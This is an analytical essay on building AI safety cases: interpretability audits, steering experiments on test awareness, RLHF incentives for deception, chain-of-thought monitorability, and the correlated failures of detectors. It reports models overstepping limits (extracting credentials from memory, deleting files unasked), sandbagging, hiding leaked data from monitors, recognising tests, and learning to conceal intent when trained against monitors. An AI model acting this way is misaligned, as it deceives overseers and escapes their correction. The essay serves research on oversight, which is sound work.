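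On average, an extra white-box tool improved this auditor's success by about seven percentage points for one type of model and by roughly nothing for another. The average for the first type includes honesty steering, which made the auditor worse, so the best tools added more than seven points. The results are still discouraging for a safety case that relies on interpretability to find unknown problems. But the benchmark measures how well one agent uses a tool, not how much information the tool provides. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools with accurate evidence often failed to help because the agent didn't use them enough, couldn't pick out the useful results, or didn't turn them into a correct guess, so a stronger investigator might do better.

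A developer choosing a second method should care more about which failures it catches that the first one misses than about its average success rate. Petri lowered the average, but with its summaries the agent recognised models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17. It did worse at finding a hidden concern for animal welfare, with 37 successes, down from 60.

The success rates are optimistic because the researchers knew the hidden behaviour and could see when one of the ten guesses was right. A developer auditing a new model would have to work out which of the ten, if any, was true.

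### Checking what an internal signal means

Using behavioural tests to check interpretability findings is just as important as the reverse, because a developer who relies on a feature in a safety case needs to know what that feature does.

Anthropic found a case in which a user asked Claude Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model didn't have the credentials to sign it. The model searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was most active when the model suggested reading the memory. A natural guess is that this feature encourages risky actions, so amplifying it would make the model search harder for credentials.

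Amplifying the feature reduced the credential search, and the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but the model didn't seem to consider reading the memory and tried to do the job by ordinary means instead. In some other scenarios, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, while stronger amplification made it rarer. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative attitude towards it, and that the negative attitude has the larger effect when the feature is strong enough.

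Someone who tested the feature at a single strength could have misunderstood what it does. An alarm based on it might still work, since the feature was active while the model searched for credentials. But a developer who suppressed the feature to make the model safer would also remove whatever makes the model refuse.

In another experiment, Anthropic took transcripts of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and cut each one off just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files that nobody had asked it to delete. The researchers then had the model continue each transcript many times under different kinds of steering. Steering towards peacefulness or relaxation made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration, paranoia, caution or perfectionism made them rarer. The model seems to have been more careful when it stopped to think, and steering towards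 calm made it stop to think less often.

Anthropic then looked at unsteered transcripts and found the same pattern. Before a destructive action, the positive emotion directions were more active on average, and the negative and cautious ones less active, than in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think. The steering shows that the directions can affect behaviour, and the unsteered comparison makes it more likely that they normally do. A developer who relied on the directions' labels would probably have set an alarm for frustration, which in this case made destructive actions less likely.

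Honesty steering in *AuditBench* shows the same problem. The researchers calculated the steering direction from pairs of honest and dishonest responses, but steering with it still made the hidden behaviours harder to find.

A feature's label can also go out of date. Anthropic reports that the effects of individual features often changed late in training. A developer should therefore test the features that matter on the version it plans to release, even if they behaved as expected in an earlier one.

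### Whether steering creates an unnatural state

The main objection to these experiments is Grosse's worry that steering produces unnatural activations. If it does, a model's behaviour under steering might be poor evidence of how it behaves when it sincerely believes a situation is real.

The experiments partly support this. In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete files that would incriminate it. With a test direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic notes that this is unusual, because the model normally reasons aloud when it misbehaves in such scenarios. The steering may have made it take every available action without considering the ethics, or made it reason less well. The researchers chose the steering strength by trial and error to get the largest effect without obvious damage. They used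 a classifier to exclude garbled transcripts, but a model can be impaired and still write clear sentences. One of the models that Heidari and colleagues steered returned empty responses at high strengths.

The usual reply is to steer against random features as a control. If general damage caused the misbehaviour, steering against random features should have caused some too, but in Sonnet 4.5's honeypots it caused none. This rules out the crudest version of the objection, but the control has weaknesses. Anthropic matched the length of the random features to that of the other features, but not to that of the directions derived from pairs of prompts. A random feature may also be unrelated to the scenario, and steering against it would then disturb the model less than steering against a relevant one. A fairer comparison would include directions that are relevant to the scenario but unrelated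 to whether it is a test, such as one for office emails.

The test directions may also partly represent something else. If one of them combined "this is a test" with "behave ethically", suppressing it would cause misbehaviour even in a model whose behaviour didn't depend on recognising tests. Anthropic can't rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't appear to represent ethics.

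Unsteered runs avoid the objection. Anthropic collected 1,000 responses that the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 gave to the honeypots, and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The four features that had grown during training predicted which of these responses were misaligned, but only slightly better than chance. This supports the idea that test recognition prevents some misbehaviour in normal runs. It also suggests that the features account for only a small part of it, so the steered rate shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the rate in real use.

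Steering results are therefore more useful for casting doubt on a low misbehaviour score than for estimating the true rate. If misbehaviour rises under steering, the developer has reason to distrust the original score, even if part of the rise is artificial. If it doesn't rise, the developer can trust the score only slightly more, because the model may recognise tests through a direction that the researchers didn't find. Anthropic says that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough, and that developers also need to see it acting normally in realistic, high-stakes situations.

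More realistic tests would remove the need for steering, and AISI tried to make them when it tested Claude Opus 5 for sabotage of safety research. Anthropic reports that the model mentioned it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs in the main evaluation, and AISI credits the low rate mainly to its new methods. But when AISI paired real data with an imitation of it and asked Opus 5 which was real, the model was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI said it couldn't be confident that Opus 5's good results would carry over to real use, since the model might have recognised the tests and acted on this without mentioning it.

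## Evidence from training and from written reasoning

A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, but it can't change the record of how its developers trained it. If training never rewarded deception, there is less reason to expect the model to be deceptive, even if it is good at recognising tests. The incentives analysis, the third of Anthropic's safety case sketches, describes a hypothetical experiment to find out whether training rewards deception.

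### The incentives experiment

The imagined developer wants a model it can trust to grade safety tests and monitor other models. It trains this model only by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a preference model, trained on people's judgements, scores each answer. Before this stage, a language model can imitate many characters, some of them deceptive, and RLHF might make the deceptive ones more common. Anthropic counts an answer as strategic deception if the model tries to make the user or the preference model believe something false because of what it expects that belief to lead to.

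1. The developer gives the model a private scratchpad to reason in before it answers. The preference model never sees the scratchpad.
2. The developer adjusts the system prompt and fine-tunes the model until it deceives between 10% and 90% of the time.
3. A weaker model, which isn't capable of undermining oversight, reads the scratchpads and labels each answer as deceptive or honest.
4. The developer compares the average reward of the two groups.
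5. It sorts the scratchpads into clusters and checks whether any kind of deception earns more than honest answers do on average.
6. It runs the RLHF training and tracks how often the model deceives.

In the sketch, honest answers earn more, no cluster of deceptive answers does better than the honest average, and deception declines throughout training.

A simple model shows why the starting rate matters. Let *p* be the probability of a deceptive answer, and let *R*_D and *R*_H be the average rewards for deception and honesty. The expected reward is *pR*_D + (1 − *p*)*R*_H. If training adjusts a number *θ*, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)), then the slope of the expected reward is

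*p*(1 − *p*)(*R*_D − *R*_H)

Training therefore makes deception more common if deception earns more reward than honesty. The strength of this effect also depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model deceives. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10% or 90%, and about 0.001 when it is 0.1%. If a model starts out deceiving once in a thousand answers, its rate of deception could look stable for a long time even in training that rewards deception.

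The clusters matter because an average can hide a successful kind of deception. Suppose honest answers earn 6 points, clumsy lies earn 2 and flattering lies earn 8. If nine in ten deceptive answers are clumsy, deception earns 2.6 points on average, so training seems to discourage it. The rate of deception would fall at first as the clumsy lies disappeared, then rise as the flattering ones spread.

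### Three assumptions

The argument depends on the pretrained model not already being consistently deceptive when it grades or monitors. The experiment doesn't test this, so the developer needs other evidence for it. A model that was already deceptive could also avoid trying behaviours that it didn't want training to reinforce (exploration hacking), which would make the reward comparison misleading. Occasional deception can also survive training. If the pretrained model deceives 1% of the time and RLHF neither rewards nor punishes this, the final model may do the same. Anthropic suggests that this might be acceptable in a grader, since it could change a test's results by at most 1%.

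The second assumption is that written reasoning is at least as powerful as any reasoning the model can do without writing it down. If so, training that rewards hidden deceptive reasoning should also reward deceptive reasoning in the scratchpad, where the developer can see it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example that casts some doubt on this assumption. Researchers asked the model a trivia question and told it to think about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. A trivia question needs little reasoning, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a harder task inside unrelated text. But Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, and AISI's tests suggest that the length of such tasks may have grown about tenfold.

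Changes to model design could weaken the assumption further. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra alarmed several safety experts, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until models' reasoning is completely opaque. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture didn't cause the change in how well Astra controls its written reasoning.

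The third assumption is that any change that makes the model more deceptive in use will also show up during training. This could fail if RLHF teaches the model to plan more, because the planning might be harmless on training prompts but lead to scheming in unfamiliar situations. The developer could run the model with its scratchpad in those situations, but the model might behave differently without one.

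The experiment also relies on the scratchpad accurately recording the model's reasoning. In the second step, the developer fine-tunes the model to reach a chosen rate of deception. If that fine-tuning targets the scratchpad text, the model may learn to write deceptive reasoning that has little to do with its answers.

Nobody seems to have published a full version of this experiment for a frontier model, but a related investigation began in November 2026. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from the evaluation company Apollo Research is to spend four months inside OpenAI. One claim the team will assess is that training did not incentivise subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions. Another, close to the sketch's second assumption, is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

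### What written reasoning can show

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they act or answer. Like the scratchpad, it can reveal why a model did something. If a coding agent leaves a flaw in a program, a reviewer can't tell from the code alone whether it was a mistake or sabotage, but the agent may have written that it would leave the flaw in. The chain of thought can also reveal sandbagging, because a low score doesn't show whether the model was trying.

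Developers have needed this help more as models have improved. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* reports that the company's agents found ways to cheat that were more complex and harder to detect as it scaled up reinforcement learning.

Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor, usually another AI model, can work out what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI released most of a set of tests for measuring it. There are three kinds:

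- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the input, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, such as the theorems it used in a proof.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something about the result that researchers can check, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

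The score, called g-mean², is

(share of true cases the monitor detects) × (share of other cases it correctly clears)

The score multiplies the share of cheating a monitor detects by the share of honest work it clears. A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. A safety case needs the two shares separately, because a monitor that detects 72% of cheating with no false alarms also scores 0.72 but would be much more practical as an alarm.

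In an intervention test, a single answer can't show whether a hint mattered. Suppose a model chooses answer C in 20% of runs without a hint and in 60% with one. The hint then accounts for about 40 of every 60 C answers given with it, but researchers can't tell which 40. They also have to pick questions where the hint has a real effect, and some hints that have none will seem to work by chance. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the method therefore uses one set of responses to choose the questions and a fresh set to calculate the score.

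### Measurements before GPT-6 Astra

The results were encouraging until recently. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers found that monitors given the chain of thought did substantially better than those given only actions, and that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make reasoning more monitorable without anyone aiming for it. The developers of the model Beam found that it matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size, on the process tests.

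Researchers also measure how well models can control their chains of thought, since a model that can do this on request might be able to hide its reasoning from a monitor. They give the model a problem and an instruction about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor and treated this kind of control as a possible future problem.

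It is unclear how well controllability predicts monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and on the monitorability test. A high controllability score is therefore a warning about what a model could do, but the developer still has to measure what a monitor catches.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

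OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The main reason is that Astra writes shorter chains of thought, and sometimes almost nothing. On several tests, most of the gap closes when researchers compare chains of thought of the same length, but on others it remains. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that change.

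Controllability, meaning how often a model follows instructions about how to reason, rose sharply. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the rate was 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5, 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When researchers told Astra to underperform on tests without being noticed, it evaded monitors designed to detect sandbagging.

Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only its actions, but some of this improvement is misleading. In one test, researchers gave both models a hidden side task of leaking confidential figures. Sol often concealed the figures in image metadata or the first letters of lines, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. Astra was easier to catch because it was worse at hiding the leak, so a more skilful model with the same aim would be harder to catch.

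OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that most of the evasion happened when researchers had told the model to evade monitors and that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought, which had become less informative. If the monitor was less than about 47% (34/73) as likely to catch severe misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, then Astra misbehaved more often. A drop that large seems unlikely for acts such as deleting data, which are visible without any reasoning, but the comparison is much weaker evidence about subtle misbehaviour.

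### Why a training target loses its value

If a monitor can read a model's intention to cheat, it is tempting to penalise the model for having it. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for passing a task's tests and loses 1 point if a monitor finds cheating in its chain of thought. Honest work passes 60% of the time. The average rewards are:

| Behaviour | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
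| Honest work | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cheating and writing about it | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheating without writing about it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Penalizing the agent when the monitor catches it cheating would train it away from open cheating, and the alarms would stop. But silent cheating, which the monitor doesn't detect, would then earn the most reward. A lack of alarms was a sign of honest work before this training, but afterwards it would also be consistent with silent cheating. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it wouldn't apply to cheating that goes undetected.

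In 2025, OpenAI found that optimising the chain of thought may improve performance in the short run, but doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can teach a model to hide its intent (quoted by thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*). Training against a probe or a dictionary feature would create the same problem. As a general precaution, Anthropic's sketches therefore exclude from training any measurement that the safety case will need, unless training on it is part of the case's design.

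### Accidental grading, and hiding the reasoning

Keeping a signal out of training is difficult in practice. OpenAI had a policy against grading chains of thought, but an automated search found that graders had seen them in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

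OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability from accidentally grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Giving graders access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that these findings removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident had caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these measurements to detect.

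For instance, suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected runs, and graders had penalized it only in those cases. The affected runs were 1.5% of the total, so this would have happened in about 15 runs per million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The model might still have learned to stop mentioning such goals without any change in its monitorability score, because the tests cover other things. Redwood Research estimated about a 3% chance that grading had suppressed something of this kind. Even a tiny fraction of a frontier training run may involve more training than most published experiments on the subject.

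In September 2026, OpenAI recommended preventing automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, as part of wider training guidelines reported by The Indian Express. A grader that receives only the model's actions and final answer can't reward or punish its reasoning. In a safety case, the developer would need records of what every grader received, because companies that meant to keep reasoning from graders have exposed it by accident.

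This practice removes only the direct pressure. Rewards for well-behaved answers can also change how a model reasons, and a developer that trains a new model on an older model's outputs may pass on the older model's habits. Hiding the reasoning may therefore not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did no significant grading of GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought, yet the model's controllability rose during reinforcement learning. The company is still investigating why.

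### Accepting or rejecting a finished model

A developer can use a detector without training on it by testing the finished model once and releasing it only if it passes. Training on a detector gives feedback on every sample, possibly millions of times, and each update can move the model towards whatever avoids an alarm. A single test after training can't have this effect because the model is no longer being updated.

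The protection weakens if the developer keeps retraining and testing until a model passes. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 developers each train one model, and 800 of the models are honest and 200 are deceptive. The detector clears every honest model and catches 180 of the deceptive ones, so 820 models pass, of which 20 (2.4%) are deceptive.

The other 180 developers retrain and retest their models. Suppose each retraining has a 30% chance of removing the deception, a 10% chance of hiding it from the detector and a 60% chance of changing nothing.

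| Stage | Models passed so far | Deceptive models among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 820 | 20 | 2.4% |
| After one retraining | 892 | 38 | 4.3% |
| After two | 935 | 49 | 5.2% |
| After everyone has passed | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |

Of the 180 models that failed the first test, 135 end up honest and 45 end up deceptive but undetected. A model that passes after retraining therefore has a 25% chance of being deceptive, about ten times the chance for a model that passed the first test. Retraining reduced the number of deceptive models from 200 to 65, but the detector now misses all 65, even though nobody used its score as a reward.

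The result depends mostly on how developers respond to a failure. If they find and remove the part of training that rewarded deception, they are much more likely to fix the deception than to hide it. If they make small changes until the detector stops flagging the model, the odds may be worse than three to one. A safety case should therefore report every failed attempt and what changed after it. A developer could also keep a second detector unused until the end. If it caught 80% of the 65 deceptive models and rejected no honest ones, 13 deceptive models would remain among 948, or 1.4%. The developer could then discard the rejected models, but retraining them against the second detector would start to make that detector less useful too.

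### The cost of leaving the signal out

Keeping a signal out of training means giving up a way to improve the model, and rejecting a finished model can waste months of training. Penalising deceptive reasoning may prevent some deception, so a developer that avoids doing so to preserve its evidence could end up with a worse model.

With the numbers above, testing once and discarding every failure removes 18% of all models and leaves 2.4% of the released models deceptive. Suppose training on the detector makes it useless as a test. The training would then have to reduce deception from 20% to below 2.4% to give safer releases, or to below 6.5% if the alternative is retraining until every model passes. It might do this, but the developer couldn't use the same detector to check. Without another test, the developer would have less evidence that the model was safe, even if it was safer.

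Some researchers want to train for openness instead of clean-looking reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proposes training methods meant to make reasoning easier to monitor, and evaluates them by changing a problem in a known way and checking whether a monitor detects the effect. Because researchers know what they changed, they can tell when the model has left something out. Training for openness avoids rewarding silence, but a model could learn to disclose planted hints and still leave out its own reasons for cheating. A developer that trained this way would need different kinds of tests to show that the openness carried over to other cases.

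Anthropic acknowledges in its sketch that keeping its features entirely out of training might have drawbacks, and suggests that a weaker commitment could be enough. One version would be to train on some signals and reserve others. The reserved signals are useful only if training on the others doesn't suppress them too. For example, a probe trained to recognise discussion of deception in the chain of thought might stop working once the model learned not to write about it. The developer could check this on a model organism by penalising deceptive reasoning in its chain of thought and then measuring how often the reserved probe still detects such reasoning.

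## How lines of evidence add up, and how they fail together

A detector kept in reserve is useful if it catches deceptive models that the other detectors miss. The retraining example assumed that a second detector would catch 80% of the 65 models the first missed. That figure may be too high, because those 65 models are probably unusually good at hiding. A detector that catches 80% of deceptive models in general could catch far fewer of them. Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make systems more reliable by running several versions of a program at once. The formula they worked out applies to any two ways of finding flaws.

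### The chance that both methods miss

Suppose that misaligned models come in several kinds. Kind *i* makes up a share *qᵢ* of them. One method misses a fraction *xᵢ* of that kind, and another method misses a fraction *yᵢ*. Suppose also that the misses are independent within a kind, so that slipping past one method doesn't make a model of that kind any more likely to slip past the other. The chance that both methods miss a misaligned model is then

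P(both miss) = Σ *qᵢxᵢyᵢ*

Let *X* = Σ *qᵢxᵢ* and *Y* = Σ *qᵢyᵢ* be the average miss rates. The covariance of the two miss rates is

Cov(*x*, *y*) = Σ *qᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *X*)(*yᵢ* − *Y*)

It is positive if the methods tend to do badly on the same kinds of model, and negative if each does well where the other does badly. Multiplying out the brackets gives Σ *qᵢxᵢyᵢ* − *XY*, so

P(both miss) = *XY* + Cov(*x*, *y*)

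People who multiply two average miss rates together get *XY*, which is right only if the covariance is zero.

In a hypothetical example, 90% of misaligned models are ordinary and 10% actively conceal their flaws. A developer has an audit and can add one of two probes.

| Method | Misses among ordinary models | Misses among concealing models | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 10% | 90% | 18% |
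| Probe A | 10% | 80% | 17% |
| Probe B | 20% | 5% | 18.5% |

With probe A, the chance that both methods miss is

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.081

or 8.1%. Multiplying the averages would give 3.1%, and the other 5 percentage points are the covariance. With probe B, the chance is

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0225

or 2.25%, which is less than the 3.3% that independence predicts. Probe B is slightly worse than probe A on average, but the pair that includes it misses less than a third as many models.

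The audit changes the mix of misaligned models that the probe has to catch. Concealing models make up 10% of misaligned models before the audit but half of those that pass it. Probe A misses 17% of all misaligned models but 45% of those that pass the audit, while probe B misses only 12.5% of those that pass. A developer choosing a second method should therefore measure its miss rate on the misaligned models that get past the first.

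Adding a third method with the same weakness as the audit would help little. If it also missed 10% of ordinary models and 90% of concealing ones, 6.6% of misaligned models would get past all three methods, compared with 8.1% for the audit and probe A alone. The real figure could be higher, because some concealing models may be better at concealment than others, and the methods' misses would then be correlated even among concealing models.

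### Where the formula comes from

In the 1980s, some engineers reasoned that if two teams wrote the same program without talking to each other, the programs would fail independently. A pair of programs that each failed once in a thousand uses would then fail together once in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this reasoning is wrong. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. If *θ* is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, the chance that two such programs both fail is

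(average *θ*)² + Var(*θ*)

This is the covariance formula with *x* = *y*. A variance can't be negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and more often whenever some inputs are harder than others.

Assuming that failures are independent can greatly underestimate how often they coincide. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37%. If the failures were independent, the pair would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs, about a hundredth as often.

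*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that deliberately work in different ways, such as by using different programming languages or testing methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative because inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for the other. Littlewood and colleagues warn that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also describe how two methods that are each worse on average can together beat two better ones if they differ enough, as probe B does here.

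The same mathematics applies to hardware. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) uses the example of an emergency cooling system with two identical pumps. If one pump doesn't start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail as well. In the worst case, 10% of conditions stop every pump and the rest stop none, so both pumps fail 10% of the time, as often as a single pump would. If each pump instead had an independent 10% chance of failing whatever the conditions, both would fail only 1% of the time.

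### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. After each program had passed 200 random test cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million more and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

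Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Average failure rates can be a poor guide to how often two programs fail together. Program 7 failed on 71 tests, and program 12, from the other university, also failed on all 71. Program 22 was the least reliable in the experiment, with 9,656 failures to program 12's 427, but it never failed on the same test as program 7. As a backup for program 7, program 22 would therefore have been far better than program 12.

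About half the faults involved more than one program. Many of these shared faults came from misunderstanding the problem. For example, four programmers assumed they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer works at limited precision. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem had been hardest.

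The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the tenfold figure doesn't carry over to other software, let alone to AI detectors. Redundancy still helped on average. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some of these groups were considerably worse than some of the single programs, so a developer can't rely on the average for a particular combination.

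The benefit also depends on how a developer combines the results. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of flaw, and each of three detectors catches a different kind and misses the other two. A developer that acts on any alarm catches every flaw, but one that waits for two detectors to agree catches none. Under the second rule, three copies of one detector would do better, because they would catch a third of the flaws. However, acting on any alarm produces more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of sound models, and these errors are independent, the three together wrongly flag about 14%.

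In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. A developer faces the same limit on a smaller scale. If it ran an audit and a probe on 100 independent model organisms and each was caught by at least one method, it could conclude only that fewer than 3% would probably escape both. That bound would apply only to models like the organisms.

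### Updating on two passes

The chance that a misaligned model passes both tests isn't the chance that a model which passed is misaligned. Bayes' rule connects the two. Let *π* be the probability of misalignment before testing, *m* the chance that a misaligned model passes both tests, and *s* the chance that a sound one does. Then

P(misaligned | passed both) = *πm* / (*πm* + (1 − *π*)*s*)

Suppose that *π* is 10% and *s* is 90%. With probe A, *m* is 0.081, so the probability is

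0.0081 / (0.0081 + 0.81) ≈ 1.0%

The table compares this with other results. For the audit alone, it assumes that a sound model passes 95% of the time.

| Tests passed | Chance that a misaligned model passes | Remaining probability of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10% |
| Audit | 18% | 2.1% |
| Audit and probe A, wrongly assuming independence | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Audit and probe A | 8.1% | 1.0% |
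| Audit and probe B | 2.25% | 0.3% |

If the developer removed the probe's evidence to see how much depended on it, the probability would go back up to 2.1% in both cases. Probe A had cut it roughly in half and probe B by a factor of more than seven.

The 10% starting point is a guess, and a reviewer who prefers a different one will find it easier to work with odds. Passing the audit and probe A multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.081/0.9 = 0.09, and passing the audit and probe B multiplies them by 0.025. A reviewer who started at 50% would end up at about 8.3% with probe A and 2.4% with probe B.

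Nobody knows what share of misaligned models would conceal their flaws, either. If the share were 30% instead of 10%, the remaining probability would rise from 1.0% to 2.7% with probe A but stay at about 0.3% with probe B. If every misaligned model concealed its flaws, the figures would be 8.2% and 0.6%. Combining methods with different weaknesses therefore also makes the conclusion depend less on a number that the developer can't measure.

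### Arguments with two legs

Some safety cases support the same claim with two separate arguments, which engineers call "legs". For the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, one leg was based on the quality of the development process and the other on direct evaluation of the finished system. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) tried to work out how much confidence a second leg adds.

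Each leg consists of evidence and assumptions that together support a claim with a certain confidence. Two independent legs that each gave 90% confidence would both be wrong only 1% of the time, for a combined confidence of 99%. Bloomfield and Littlewood think legs will rarely be independent. They argue that using different people for each leg doesn't guarantee independence, citing a study of physicists' estimates of constants such as the speed of light, in which over a century of checking by rival laboratories did not prevent overconfidence.

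They also show why more evidence of the same kind eventually stops helping. Let *α* be the doubt that remains about a claim if the assumptions are true, and let *r* be the probability that they are true. If the claim is treated cautiously as false whenever the assumptions are false, the total doubt is at most

*αr* + (1 − *r*)

More tests can reduce *α* but leave 1 − *r* unchanged.

The coding agent's 2,000 clean reviews gave 95% confidence that it plants noticeable flaws in fewer than 0.15% of tasks. This assumed that the agent didn't recognise the tests and behave differently as a result. Suppose the developer is 80% sure of that assumption and treats the 95% as a probability, as Bloomfield and Littlewood do in a similar example.

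| Evidence | *α* | *r* | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 clean tasks | 5% | 80% | 76% |
| 4,000 clean tasks | 0.25% | 80% | 80% |
| 2,000 clean tasks, plus evidence that the agent didn't recognise them | 5% | 95% | 90% |

Doubling the number of tests adds four percentage points, and more tests could never raise confidence above 80%. If a steering experiment made the developer 95% sure of the assumption, confidence would rise to 90% without any more tests. A second line of evidence can therefore raise confidence a lot, even if it doesn't support the claim directly, if it addresses the most doubtful assumption behind the first.

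A second leg adds little if both legs depend on the same doubtful assumption. Suppose again that each leg gives 90% confidence, and that the claim is safe as long as either leg is sound. If all of the doubt comes from a shared assumption, the second leg adds nothing and confidence stays at 90%. If half of the doubt comes from a shared assumption, confidence rises to about 95%, well short of the 99% that two independent legs would give. An audit and a deception probe could easily share an assumption in this way. If the developer validated both on the same model organisms, and real misalignment looks different from the flaws in those organisms, both detection rates would be wrong for the same reason.

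*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies this kind of overlap in more detail. It considers an argument with two legs, a set of tests and a formal check that the program meets its specification. The tests need an "oracle", a way of deciding whether each output is right, and an error in the specification may well lead to an error in the oracle. In one fairly plausible example, adding the formal check still reduced doubt about the claim to a third of what it had been.

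Littlewood and Wright also found cases where a completely successful second leg lowers overall confidence. This could happen, for example, if a vague specification is easier to satisfy than a correct one. Passing the formal check would then be a reason to doubt the specification, and so also the oracle behind the tests. They take no position on whether such cases occur when experts judge real systems.

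Something similar could happen with an AI model's written reasoning. Suppose that after an audit there is still a 10% chance that the model is misaligned, and the developer then finds nothing suspicious in its chain of thought. If training taught misaligned models to leave out suspicious reasoning, perhaps 90% of them would produce a clean record. Perhaps only 60% of sound models would, because the others sometimes mention graders for innocent reasons. The clean record would then raise the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 14%. The developer should therefore ask how likely the result would be if the model were misaligned, not just whether it looks reassuring.

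Researchers are still looking for practical ways to do these calculations for whole safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose a method that uses the way a case breaks its main claim into smaller ones.

### Failures that alignment methods share

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to AI safety methods. Ten protections that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. To see where current methods fall between these extremes, they checked seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make a method fail.

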